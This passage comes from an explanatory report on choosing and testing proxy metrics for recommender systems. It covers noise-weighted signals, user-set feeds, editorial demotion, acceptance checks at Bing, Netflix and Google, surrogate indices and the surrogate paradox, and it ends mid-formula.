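- **Noise** is the variance of the platform's predictions of the behaviour.
- **Strategy-robustness** is how costly it is for publishers to induce the behaviour artificially.

If the prediction errors for different behaviours are independent, the best weight for the user is proportional to

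value-faithfulness ÷ variance

Suppose a favourable survey answer is 30 percentage points more likely for the better item, but answers are scarce, so predictions of them have a standard deviation of 0.3. A like is only 10 points more likely for the better item, but likes are plentiful, so predictions of them have a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Weighting | Chance that the better item ranks first |
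|---|---|
| Survey answers only | 76% |
| Likes only | 76% |
| Survey 3, likes 1 (in proportion to faithfulness) | 78% |
| Survey 1, likes 3 (faithfulness ÷ variance) | 84% |

Likes should get three times the weight of survey answers here, even though they are only a third as faithful, because the survey answers are noisier. So a platform that gives a survey a small weight may be allowing for noise rather than ignoring its users. Collecting more answers would reduce the noise and justify a larger weight.

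In the model, both publishers put the same effort into gaming the ranking with artificial clicks or likes, so their efforts cancel out and the better item ranks first as often as before. The best weights for users therefore don't depend on how easily publishers can fake each behaviour. Publishers do waste less effort, though, when the weight is on behaviours that are hard to fake. These results assume that gaming is equally hard for both publishers and doesn't change what the item is worth to the user. If a dishonest publisher can produce bait with less effort than an honest one, the efforts don't cancel, and users lose too.

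#### A trial on Facebook links

Milli and colleagues applied the method to a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They ranked links from 2017 that had at least 100,000 views in a month, using the six reactions Facebook offered. The data contained no measure of value, so they assumed a "love" reaction was worth 1 and every other reaction was worth its correlation with "love". They used each month's data to set the weights for the next month.

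Their weights produced more user value than Facebook's own, which at the time counted every emoji reaction as five likes. They also beat weights that did not account for noise. The top links contained less misinformation and came from higher-quality sites, according to fact-checkers and expert ratings.

The gain in user value is mainly evidence of how the method handles noise, because the weights and the measure of success depend on the same assumption about "love". The results on misinformation and site quality are stronger evidence, since neither was used to set the weights. "Love" is also an odd measure of the value of news, because readers can be grateful for a report about a flood and react with a sad face. The trial gave everyone the same ranking and couldn't test how publishers would respond.

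### Letting users set the ranking

A platform could also let users say what they want before it ranks anything. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that builds Bluesky feeds from plain-language requests, such as a request for thoughtful posts from climate policy experts. A language model suggests sources and rules for what to include, then scores posts against the request. The user decides how to balance relevance, recency and popularity, and can edit the settings at any time.

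Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai, a feed builder, in a several-week study. They discovered new content and filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to, and some struggled. People willing to spend weeks testing a feed builder are probably more patient with it than most. Bluesky's own app, Attie, brought a similar idea to a wider public in March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026).

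MySky, a Bluesky feed from the GreenEarth project, requires less effort from its users. It predicts how engaging each post will be and scores how constructive it is. Qualities such as reasoning and curiosity raise the constructiveness score, while scapegoating and moral outrage lower it. Users set the balance between the two scores with sliders. If one post scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, and another scores 0.4 and 0.7, the second ranks higher once constructiveness has more than about 44% of the weight.

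*Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 people were using MySky by the end of August 2026. MySky's settings panel shows the whole ranking process (AT Protocol, *MySky*), and *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms* (Stray, 2026) invites other developers to copy it. Sliders let users decide how much weight to give constructiveness, but the designers and Google Jigsaw's software determine what counts as constructive.

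Some people choose an engagement-based feed when they are free to pick. A Bluesky feed called For You finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows what else they have liked. It has more than 50,000 likes, according to For You's *Most Liked Custom Feed on Bluesky*. Its users had to seek it out, so their choice is better evidence for likes as a proxy than the behaviour of people who have never changed a default.

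#### Effort and defaults

Most people never use such controls, so the company still chooses the proxy for them. On most platforms represented at the workshop, only a few percent of users adjusted the ranking in any way other than by following accounts. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Because the default had such a large effect, neither figure shows how many people want the counts hidden.

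A user control can improve the ranking even if few people use it. Facebook trained a model on lightweight negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post. Using the model's predictions in the ranking raised "worth your time" scores by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. But people also report posts to hurt their opponents, so some platforms cap how much such signals count.

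KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025) argues that policymakers present a false choice between today's default feeds and chronological ones. Bonsai and MySky show that other designs are feasible. People make little use of controls, which suggests that improving the default will help most people more than adding options.

#### What people want to want

Iyer describes the aim of such designs as giving people "what they want to want". One objection is that people describe an ideal self, asking for long articles about climate policy that they then skip. Their requests can also have effects they didn't intend. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what Twitter users said they wanted, users saw fewer tweets from their political opponents.

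A user may skip the articles and still have meant the request, just as someone may miss a gym session and still want to be fit. A setting that a user keeps for months is better evidence than one survey answer, unless she has forgotten about it. A platform could remind her of it occasionally, show her what she has watched since, and ask whether she wants to keep it.

### Editorial values

A recommender that optimized for the results of a perfect viewer survey would still recommend some false videos. Goodrow writes that people may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but that YouTube doesn't want to recommend them. For news and information, YouTube therefore lets other judgements override clicks, watch time and surveys.

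YouTube produces these judgements much as it produces survey predictions, except that the ratings come from trained evaluators instead of viewers. The evaluators consider, for example, whether a video delivers what it promises, what expertise its subject requires and the speaker's reputation. Medical doctors help to assess health claims. A model then extends the ratings to every video, and YouTube uses them to promote authoritative news and demote "borderline" content. After the demotions began in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. This shows that the demotions worked as intended, but not how much better informed viewers became.

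A newspaper can also include editorial judgement in its formula. In the Aftenposten example, personalisation moved a theatre review (68 points) above a story about interest rates (62). Suppose editors also marked each story from 0 to 100 for public importance, and this mark counted for 20% of the total. If the interest-rate story got 90 and the review got 30, their scores would become 67.6 and 60.4, and the interest-rate story would return to the top. Unlike Aftenposten's popularity mark, the importance mark wouldn't rise just because a headline attracted clicks. But it could still reflect the editors' blind spots, which readers' behaviour wouldn't correct.

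In 2021, Facebook stopped promoting political posts on the basis of predicted comments and shares. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also ranked political and health content differently from other content. A platform can remove an unreliable proxy for one subject without judging individual posts, but the remaining signals then determine the ranking.

Editorial ranking can be criticised as paternalistic. When a viewer gives a flat-Earth video five stars and YouTube demotes it anyway, YouTube is overruling her stated opinion. One defence is that she would probably withdraw the stars if she knew the facts. This works well for a video claiming that orange juice cures cancer, since nobody with cancer wants to be wrong about that. Another defence is that false claims can harm people who never watched the video. Neither defence justifies demoting harmless videos just because evaluators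 find them vulgar or trivial.

Many disputes fall between these cases. Goodrow concedes that there is often no clear consensus on what counts as misinformation, and that the answer can depend on a person's perspective and background. People who dislike YouTube's judgement have fewer alternatives than newspaper readers, who choose a paper partly for its editors' judgement and can switch to another. But YouTube publishes the guidelines its evaluators follow, so outsiders can at least dispute the criteria.

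## Which tests does a proxy have to pass before a platform adopts it?

Minimal acceptance testing is a short list of checks that a proxy must pass before a platform uses it to rank items or approve changes. The name is a working label, not an industry standard. Companies have lists of their own. Microsoft's *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric* names six properties, from sensitivity to fairness, and calls them necessary for most metrics but perhaps not sufficient. Four checks recur in what companies have published:

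1. The proxy responds when the product really changes.
2. It falls when the company deliberately makes the product worse.
3. It agrees with the long-term outcome in past experiments.
4. Guardrail metrics hold when the proxy rises.

Engineers test a metric by taking changes whose value they already know and checking whether the metric moves in the right direction. This reverses an ordinary A/B test, in which they trust the metric and use it to learn about a change.

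*Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) describes a system for testing metrics at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. One simple metric counts a search as successful if the user clicks a result and stays there for more than 30 seconds. But someone who searches for "time in Rome Italy" may see the answer on the results page and click nothing. A feature that shows such answers helps users but lowers the metric, so an ordinary A/B test would count against the feature. Analysts can recognise this error only if they have other evidence that the feature is good. Bing kept a collection of experiments like this one for testing new metrics.

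### Does it respond to real changes?

A metric that never moves is useless for choosing between rankings, however well it represents users' interests. Microsoft calculates the chance of detecting an effect by multiplying the chance that a change really moves the metric by the chance that a test then detects the movement. If 10% of changes move a metric and tests detect 80% of those movements, tests will detect movement for 8% of all changes.

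Detection depends on how much users differ from one another. By the usual rule of thumb, the smallest relative change that a test will detect 80% of the time is

4 × (standard deviation ÷ mean) ÷ √(users in each group)

With a million users in each group and a standard deviation twice the mean, the smallest change a test can reliably detect is 0.8%. If engineers halve the standard deviation by capping extreme values, it falls to 0.4%, the same gain as quadrupling the number of users. A week-long test on all traffic in Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat and meetings app, could detect a 0.3% change in time spent in the app. According to Microsoft, the team converted this into an absolute amount of time and decided that new features could plausibly produce a change of that size.

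The simplest check using past experiments is the share in which the metric moved significantly. This share depends on the experiments as well as the metric. As *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) points out, a measure of search quality will move more often in tests of search than in tests of notifications. Chance alone produces a significant result in about 5% of tests, so a share of 6% is little evidence that the metric detects real effects. Companies also run A/A tests, in which both groups get the same product, to check that false alarms are no more common than expected.

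Responsiveness can conflict with the third check. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* reports a trade-off between how readily metrics move and how reliably their direction matches the long-term outcome. Sessions per user, for example, is hard to raise in a well-developed product but can easily fall. Microsoft therefore considers it a poor measure of success but a good guardrail metric.

### Does it fall when the product gets worse?

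Bing once ran this check by accident, when a fault in an experiment showed users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked more ads because the ads were more relevant than the results around them.

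Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search. A team that approved whatever raised queries and revenue in the short term would have approved the fault. To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't show whether a change improved search. Queries per session should fall as search improves, if people are finding answers rather than giving up. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its launch criterion.

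Total queries can be a misleading proxy. In a hypothetical example, a user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, for a total of 20. Poor results raise her average to 2.4 queries per session, so the total rises to 24. If she later cuts back to 8 sessions, the total falls to 19.2. A short test would mostly record the rise.

The case shows that queries and revenue fail the check. It doesn't show whether sessions per user passes, because the published account gives no figure for that metric during the fault.

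A metric can also rise for reasons unrelated to users. In another of the paper's experiments, engineers added code that slightly slowed the page whenever someone clicked a search result, and recorded clicks went up. The delay gave the tracking signal more time to reach the server, so Microsoft lost fewer click records.

Microsoft recommends testing important metrics on experiments whose outcome the team is sure of in advance. For example, a video service could shuffle recommendations for a small group for a few days. That makes the service worse for those people, so it is useful to reuse past experiments that harmed users by mistake. Bing's collection included experiments with known bugs that had hurt users. The damage also has to resemble the harm that the platform is worried about. Watch time would probably fall if a feed showed random videos, but that is little evidence that it would fall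 if the feed showed more compulsive ones.

### Does it agree with the long-term outcome?

Bing's staff labelled past experiments as good or bad for users by having a panel review each one with its owner, using existing metrics, user studies and feedback. Launch decisions alone were not a reliable guide, because companies launch some changes for technical reasons and shelve early versions of good ideas. Relying only on existing metrics would have favoured those metrics over any replacement. The reviews were slow, and the collection over-represented unusual experiments, so Dmitriev and Wu encouraged analysts to try their metrics on a random sample too.

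A later measurement, such as retention after two months, can replace the panel's judgement. The short-term outcome is then a surrogate, an idea that platforms took from medicine. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell whose count doctors have used as a surrogate for deaths from AIDS.

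#### The Prentice conditions

The biostatistician Ross Prentice set out the classic conditions for a surrogate in 1989. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the final outcome, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. The most demanding condition is that the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, it must make no difference who received the treatment:

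P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Suppose a video service starts playing the next episode automatically and uses first-week viewing as a surrogate for whether people stay subscribed for three months. Among people who watch ten hours in the first week, 90% of those without autoplay stay, compared with 85% of those with it. In both groups, people who watch more are more likely to stay, but the condition fails because ten hours with autoplay is a weaker sign of satisfaction than ten hours without it. The company can find this out only by waiting three months, the delay it wanted to avoid by using a surrogate.

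#### The surrogate index

One short-term outcome is unlikely to capture a change's whole effect, so Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining several into a surrogate index. The platform uses past data to fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from early behaviour. It then applies the model to everyone in a new experiment and compares the average prediction in the treatment and control groups.

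For example, a model might add 3 percentage points to a subscriber's predicted chance of staying for each day she is active in the first two weeks, and 1 point for each new series she starts. If a change raises active days by 0.2 and lowers new series by 0.1, the predicted effect is 0.6 − 0.1, or half a percentage point. The estimate is right on average only if the change affects retention entirely through those behaviours and they still predict staying as they did in the past.

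*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) summarises a check of the index on 200 A/B tests at Netflix, covering 1,098 versions of the product. Predictions from 14 days of data were consistent with the 63-day results 95% of the time. Precision for launch decisions was 79%, so the 63-day results would not have supported about one in five of the launches that the index favoured. Agreement can be higher than precision if most changes do little, because the index and the 63-day results agree whenever neither shows an effect.

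### How to build a proxy from past experiments

Tripuraneni and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, use a company's archive of A/B tests to combine several proxies into one. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between the effect that a test measures on the proxy and the true effect on the long-term outcome. For a single proxy, this is

quality = correlation between true effects ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ signal)

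The correlation is between a change's true effect on the proxy and its true effect on the long-term outcome. Noise is the variance that chance adds to the measured effect on the proxy in one test. Signal is how much the true effect on the proxy varies across changes. A proxy therefore scores higher under the formula if it agrees with the long-term outcome, and lower if it is hard to measure.

Two invented proxies show how this works. The larger test has ten times as many users, which cuts the noise to a tenth.

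| | Correlation between true effects | Noise ÷ signal in a small test | Quality in a small test | Quality in the larger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey score | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Clicks | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Clicks are the better proxy in the small test, and the survey score is better in the large one. A company that always runs small tests might reasonably prefer clicks, even though the survey score tracks what the company wants more closely.

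#### Separating true effects from shared noise

Correlating the measured effects on the proxy and the outcome across past tests usually gives the wrong answer. If the group that gets a change happens to contain more enthusiastic users, its clicks and retention will both look better, even if the change did nothing. Across many tests, these chance differences make the proxy and the outcome appear to move together.

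Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data in which the true effects have a correlation of only 0.2. The noise has twice the variance of the true effects, and the noise in the two metrics has a correlation of 0.7. The measured effects then have a correlation of about 0.53:

(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7) ÷ (1 + 2) = 1.6 ÷ 3

The remedy is to estimate the noise separately, using differences between users within each experiment to estimate how much the two metrics would vary together by chance. Subtracting this noise from the totals gives (1.6 − 1.4) ÷ (3 − 2) = 0.2, the true value. The full method does this with a statistical model of all the experiments at once. The problem is common, since many proxies in the real archive had noise correlations of around 0.6 with the long-term outcome.

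The method then picks the weights that maximize the combined proxy's quality for a test of the planned size. This is mathematically the same as choosing investments with the best return for their risk. Two proxies that nearly duplicate each other won't both get a large weight, just as an investor gains little from buying two shares that always rise and fall together.

Tripuraneni and colleagues tried this on 307 A/B tests from a large recommender, using three proxies that experts had picked. They used some of the tests to set the proxies' weights and the rest to evaluate those weights. Decision agreement in the table is the number of tests where the proxy and the long-term outcome both moved significantly in the same direction, minus the number where they moved in opposite directions, scaled so that the maximum is 1.

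| Proxy | Share of tests with a significant movement | Decision agreement | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | 18% | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Combination from an earlier method | 18% | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Metric 1 | 6% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Metric 2 | 37% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Metric 3 | 17% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Metric 1 rarely moved, and metric 2 moved often but predicted the long-term outcome less well. The new combination did better on quality than either metric, but only slightly better than the earlier method.

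A quality of 0.30 is also modest. If effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, the measured change in the proxy has the same sign as the true long-term effect about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Companies usually act only on statistically significant changes, whose signs should match more often. The method also assumes that future changes will resemble past ones, so weights from years of adjusting a photo feed may not suit the same app after it switches to video.

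### Do the guardrails hold?

A proxy can agree with the long-term outcome in most experiments and still rise when a change damages something else. To check for this, a platform lists quantities that must not worsen, such as loading time, crashes, complaints and sessions per user. It then checks how they moved in experiments that raised the proxy.

In the book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, which shares its title with the 2012 paper, Kohavi describes a later Bing experiment in which a new layout for ad titles triggered an alert because revenue was suspiciously high. Unlike the gain from the earlier fault, this one was real. Revenue rose by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States at the time, without significantly hurting the main measures of user experience. Because revenue rose sharply in both experiments, only other measures could distinguish the good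 change from the bad one.

The book's opening chapter, *Introduction and Motivation*, explains that judging changes by revenue alone could lead a company to fill its site with ads. Bing's launch criterion therefore weighs revenue against sessions per user and other measures. Unlike a strict guardrail, a weighted sum still allows a large enough gain in revenue to make up for lost sessions.

To pass a guardrail, a proxy needs test results that rule out a loss larger than the platform will accept. A test that finds no significant decline may have been too small to detect one. Suppose a platform will accept a loss of at most 0.5% in sessions, and a test estimates a loss of 0.2%, with a plausible range from a 0.8% loss to a 0.4% gain. The decline isn't significant, but the loss could still exceed the limit, so the platform should collect more data before counting this as a pass.

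### PROXIMA's three scores

Averages can also hide groups of users for whom a proxy is misleading. PROXIMA, Amudala's method for auditing proxies, adds a check for this. It gives each proxy three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Effect correlation** compares effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome across experiments, rescaled so that no correlation scores 0.5.
- **Directional accuracy** is the share of experiments in which the two effects have the same sign.
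- **Fragility** is the share of user groups in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction to the overall long-term effect.

The total is 0.6 × correlation + 0.2 × directional accuracy + 0.2 × (1 − fragility). Amudala tested PROXIMA on two public datasets, one from the advertising company Criteo and one, KuaiRec, from a short-video app. These are the results for the best proxy on each dataset.

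| | Advertising | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated A/B tests | 50 | 30 |
| Effect correlation | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Directional accuracy | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Fragility | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Total score | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Same launch decision as the long-term outcome | 100% | 96.7% |

The average agreement on launch decisions, 98.4%, is less impressive than it looks, because launching every change would have scored the same. The long-term outcome favoured launching in all 50 advertising tests and 29 of the 30 video tests. The best proxy approved all 80.

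The tests were also simulated. Amudala made the 50 advertising tests by randomly splitting one large trial that compared showing ads with not showing them. The true effect was the same in every test, so the results differed only by chance. Their correlation measures the shared noise that Tripuraneni and colleagues try to remove. Amudala acknowledges that simulated tests lack the variety of a real archive and that the method needs to be tried on companies' own experiments.

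Fragility is the most original of the three scores, but it can penalise an accurate proxy. If a change helps most users but harms the heaviest ones, a good proxy should rise overall and fall among heavy users. PROXIMA would count that fall as an error because it compares each group's proxy with the overall long-term effect. Comparing it with the same group's long-term outcome would avoid this, though the comparison would be noisy for small groups.

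### Cheap checks first

Most ideas fail, so it helps to find the failures early. Schultzberg and Ottens, both at Spotify, describe a funnel for evaluating product changes in *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (2024). They separate necessary criteria, which every successful change must meet, from sufficient ones, which establish success. For instance, a new search system that returned only music would fail a necessary criterion in an app that also has podcasts, so nobody would need an A/B test to reject it.

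Verification means checking that engineers built the product as intended, and validation means checking that it was the right product to build. Before an A/B test, engineers can run past searches through a new system and see which results change. If the new version was meant to improve long searches but mainly changes results for short ones, the team can drop it without showing it to anyone.

Running the quickest checks first saves time. Engineers can verify in an afternoon that the code counts what it should. They can then use an archive of past tests to see how often the proxy moves, and old bugs to see whether it falls when it should. Only proxies that pass these checks need to be compared with outcomes that take months to observe. The risk is that an unnecessary check rejects a good proxy. For example, a strict test of how often a proxy moves might have rejected sessions per user, one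 of Bing's most useful metrics.

### Why agree on the rule in advance?

A team that has spent months on a new proxy wants it to pass. If the checks are not fixed beforehand, the team can try different experiments, user groups and thresholds until it does. Even with fixed checks, a worthless proxy can pass by luck. Suppose a platform considers 20 worthless proxies and requires each to match the direction of at least 8 out of 10 past experiments. Each has about a 5.5% chance of passing. If their results are independent, there is a 68% chance that at least one will pass.

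In *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics*, Recht (2025) argues that statistical tests mainly serve to regulate what people do. His best-known example is the US standard for new drugs, which regulators and companies have long interpreted as requiring two randomised trials with significant results. Drug companies want to sell drugs, and software engineers want to launch features to get promoted. A rule that everyone accepts before seeing the data limits what either group can get approved. The exact threshold is partly a convention, and people who think it too weak can argue for a stricter one next time.

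On this account, an acceptance rule determines which proxies a team may use, but not what passing proves. The rule should name the experiments, the long-term outcome, the guardrails and the thresholds before anyone calculates the results. PROXIMA's suggested thresholds show why the timing matters. Amudala calls a proxy a strong candidate if its directional accuracy is at least 0.95, and tolerates fragility below 0.70. The best video proxy had already scored 0.97 for accuracy and 0.68 for fragility, so it passes both, the second only narrowly. The limits may be sensible, but this proxy can't be used to test them because its scores helped to set them.

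One weakness in the comparison with medicine is that a platform writes and applies its own rule and can waive it, whereas a drug company can't rewrite the regulator's standard after a disappointing trial.

### A proxy with a restricted job

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) reports a partly pre-committed test at Meta of a method for predicting which new versions of a conversational AI assistant will raise engagement, before any user tries them. Each version answers the same 4,832 cases, and a model scores the answers by how likely the user would be to return within six hours. A formula fitted to past experiments then converts the difference in scores into a predicted effect on engagement over a week.

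This method can fail in three ways. The six-hour return may be a poor proxy for the weekly outcome, the scoring model may score the behaviour of new assistants inaccurately, or the fixed cases and the formula may distort differences between versions. Li and colleagues warn that a better formula can't make up for a bad choice of outcome.

The researchers froze the formula and then applied it to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. Engagement changed significantly in 68 of the comparisons. The proxy predicted a clear effect in 75 and was right in 58. In the other 17, the change in engagement was not significant. The proxy never predicted the wrong direction, while the model's raw scores did so 31 times.

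All 31 errors came from comparisons between assistants of different capability levels, and the formula corrected them largely by taking those levels into account. Between assistants of the same level, the formula did only slightly better than the raw scores, and the difference could have been due to chance. Meta's teams mostly need same-level comparisons, to choose between versions of one model or between sets of instructions for it. Li and colleagues fixed the proxy in advance, but they chose how to analyse the results, including the split by level, after the outcomes were known.

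Li and colleagues use their proxy only to decide which versions of the assistant enter the queue for A/B tests, and leave launch decisions to the tests and to human reviewers. They don't treat it as a measure of user welfare, because someone may return within six hours because the assistant helped or because it didn't. Using the proxy to choose versions for testing can still hurt users if a version that would have helped them never reaches a test, so Li and colleagues recommend that people review the lowest-scoring versions before anyone rejects them.

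## Can passing those tests show that a proxy is the right one?

A team can't conclude that its proxy is the right one just because it passed these tests. "Right" here means that changes which raise the proxy also leave people better off. Even if the right proxy would pass, a wrong one can pass too, just as a patient with a fever may have malaria rather than flu.

A pass can still be evidence that a proxy is right, and it is stronger evidence the more often wrong proxies fail. Suppose a platform has 100 candidate proxies, of which 20 are right. Right proxies pass 90% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time, so 18 right ones and 24 wrong ones pass. A proxy that passes then has a 43% chance of being right, up from 20%. If the checks are so easy that wrong proxies pass 80% of the time, the chance is only 22%. A failure is stronger evidence than a pass. Only 2 of the 58 proxies that fail the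 stricter checks are right.

### What 20 agreements out of 20 establish

If a proxy points the wrong way on a share *d* of changes, its chance of agreeing with the long-term outcome in 20 independent experiments is

(1 − *d*)²⁰

This chance is 5% when *d* is about 0.14, so a perfect record in 20 experiments is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a disagreement rate as high as about 14%. At that rate, a platform that used the proxy to judge 150 more changes would misjudge about 21 of them. Lowering the limit to 5% would take a perfect record in 59 experiments, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

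Past experiments are often not independent either. If the 20 tests are five variations on each of four ideas, and variations on the same idea always agree, the platform has only four independent results, and the limit rises to 53%.

Large companies run many experiments, but few last long enough to help check a proxy. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, typically lasting three days to three months. Teams also tend to stop a test early if the change is obviously bad, so the long experiments include few very harmful changes to check a proxy against.

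Netflix has one of the better archives of past A/B tests. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) reports that in 200 of these tests, the company's surrogate index never favoured launching a version that the two-month results showed to be significantly worse. If the tests were independent, the rate of this kind of error is unlikely to exceed about 1.5%. But the index missed about 35% of the launches that the two-month results supported. Its 95% agreement with those results is less impressive than it sounds, because an index that never detected any effect would have agreed with about 79% of them.

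All these limits apply only to changes like the ones tested. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that when Netflix later compared rules for using a new proxy, it chose 123 past tests because they resembled the future tests the proxy would inform. Participants at the workshop generally agreed that surrogates work well only within one class of experiment. A surrogate that works for notifications could be very misleading for ranking.

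### Two proxies with the same record

A hypothetical platform is choosing between two proxies, one that counts clicks and one that subtracts complaints from clicks. The table shows invented results per 1,000 users.

| Experiment | Clicks | Complaints | Clicks minus complaints | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New layout | +40 | +1 | +39 | Rose |
| Slower pages | −25 | 0 | −25 | Fell |
| Better search | +15 | −2 | +17 | Rose |
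| Fewer photos | −30 | +3 | −33 | Fell |
| Next change: bolder headlines | +20 | +35 | −15 | Not yet known |

Both proxies match retention in all four past experiments, but they disagree about the bolder headlines. Even clicks *plus* complaints, which treats every complaint as a benefit, matches retention in all four. Another hundred experiments like these wouldn't show which proxy is right, because none of them would change complaints by much.

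To choose between the proxies, the platform needs an experiment that changes complaints a lot and clicks very little. Otherwise it needs evidence from outside the record that complaints matter, such as interviews with the people who complained.

### The surrogate paradox

A change can raise a proxy that causes the outcome the platform wants, and still make that outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) formally defines it as a case where a treatment raises the surrogate on average and raising the surrogate improves the final outcome on average, yet the treatment worsens the final outcome.

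Suppose half of a news app's readers are browsers, who enjoy each extra article they open, and the other half are searchers, who want one fact and get annoyed when they have to keep clicking to find it. A redesign makes facts harder to find and the front page slightly duller.

| | Effect of one extra click on satisfaction | Change in clicks | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers | +3 | −1 | −3 |
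| Searchers | −1 | +4 | −4 |
| Average | +1 | +1.5 | −3.5 |

If everyone made one more click, average satisfaction would rise by 1 point. The redesign raises average clicks by 1.5 but lowers average satisfaction by 3.5 points, and both groups are worse off. The extra clicks come from people whom clicking makes less satisfied.

A side effect can produce the same result. A redesign might bring two extra clicks that each raise satisfaction by 1 point, but also slow the app, which lowers satisfaction by 5 points. Satisfaction would then fall by 3 points overall.

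The best-known real case comes from medicine. Researchers used ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat, as a surrogate for cardiac death because the two are associated. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* reports that a drug won approval because it reduced arrhythmias, and that later trials found it increased the risk of cardiac death. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* identifies those trials as the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trials of 1989 and 1992.

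*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together rule out the paradox:

1. In both groups, people with higher values of the surrogate tend to have better final outcomes.
2. The change makes people at least as likely to exceed any given level of the surrogate.
3. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, those who got the change do at least as well as those who didn't.

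A platform can check the second condition with a short test, but it can check the third only by waiting for the final outcome, as with the most demanding Prentice condition. The autoplay example in the previous section fails the third condition.

A platform can check a surrogate by waiting for the final outcome among only some of its users and comparing it with the surrogate's prediction. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, tested such a check on data from a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. The surrogate index was off by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time, yet the check flagged a problem in just 11% of random splits of the data. A larger sample doesn't remove the problem. It makes a given error easier to detect, but it also narrows the confidence interval, so a smaller error is enough to make the interval miss the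 true effect. Chen recommends treating a failed check as a warning, but not treating a passed check as proof that the surrogate is valid.

### Agreement with retention

Most of the checks compare a proxy with retention, so they can't show that it tracks welfare any better than retention does. It may track welfare much worse. If a proxy's effects have a correlation of *a* with effects on retention, and retention's have a correlation of *b* with effects on welfare, the lowest possible correlation between the proxy and welfare is

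*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

With *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.3, the correlation between the proxy and welfare could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.69. It is certain to be positive only if *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1. So if *b* is 0.3, the proxy's correlation with retention would have to be above 0.95.

Platforms rarely know *b*, because learning it would require measuring welfare in the same experiments. Some students would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok, which suggests *b* could be low for some services. The workshop's standard example was predicting how a change to a ranking would affect daily active users six months later. Its reassuring conclusions about short experiments therefore concern business outcomes, and could all be true of a service that makes people worse off.

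### Beyond the tested range

A team that adopts a proxy looks for ways to raise it, including ways nobody had tried when the proxy passed its tests. One workshop participant described a company that finds a link between engagement at 7 days and at 60 days. The team then sends users a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 goes up, but it no longer reflects the interest that used to bring people back on day 60.

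Even a long record of good swaps can be little help. In the made-up feed from the beginning, fifty good swaps in a row put the limit on disagreement at about 6% by the arithmetic above, yet every later swap that raised watch time did harm. The limit failed because the past swaps were not a random sample of the future ones.

### Early results and settled ones

Most experts at the workshop thought that short-term and long-term effects usually point in the same direction. Microsoft, for example, could not find an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The participants thought published accounts overstate how common reversals are, because reversals make better stories, but they acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce.

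They named exceptions, including aggressive monetisation in games and changes to how a ranking treats the quality or relevance of content. When Facebook began sending only relevant notifications, time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. The second exception matters a great deal for welfare, since improving quality is one of the main ways a platform would benefit its users.

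An effect can also change in size without changing direction. At Pinterest, an experiment with badges, the markers on an app's icon, raised daily active users by 7% soon after it began but by only 2.5% later. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, describes how a test can get even the direction wrong. In this model, new users arrive every period, which we can take to be a month. Each user then has a chance of leaving for good equal to

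(1 − *q*)(1 − *e*)

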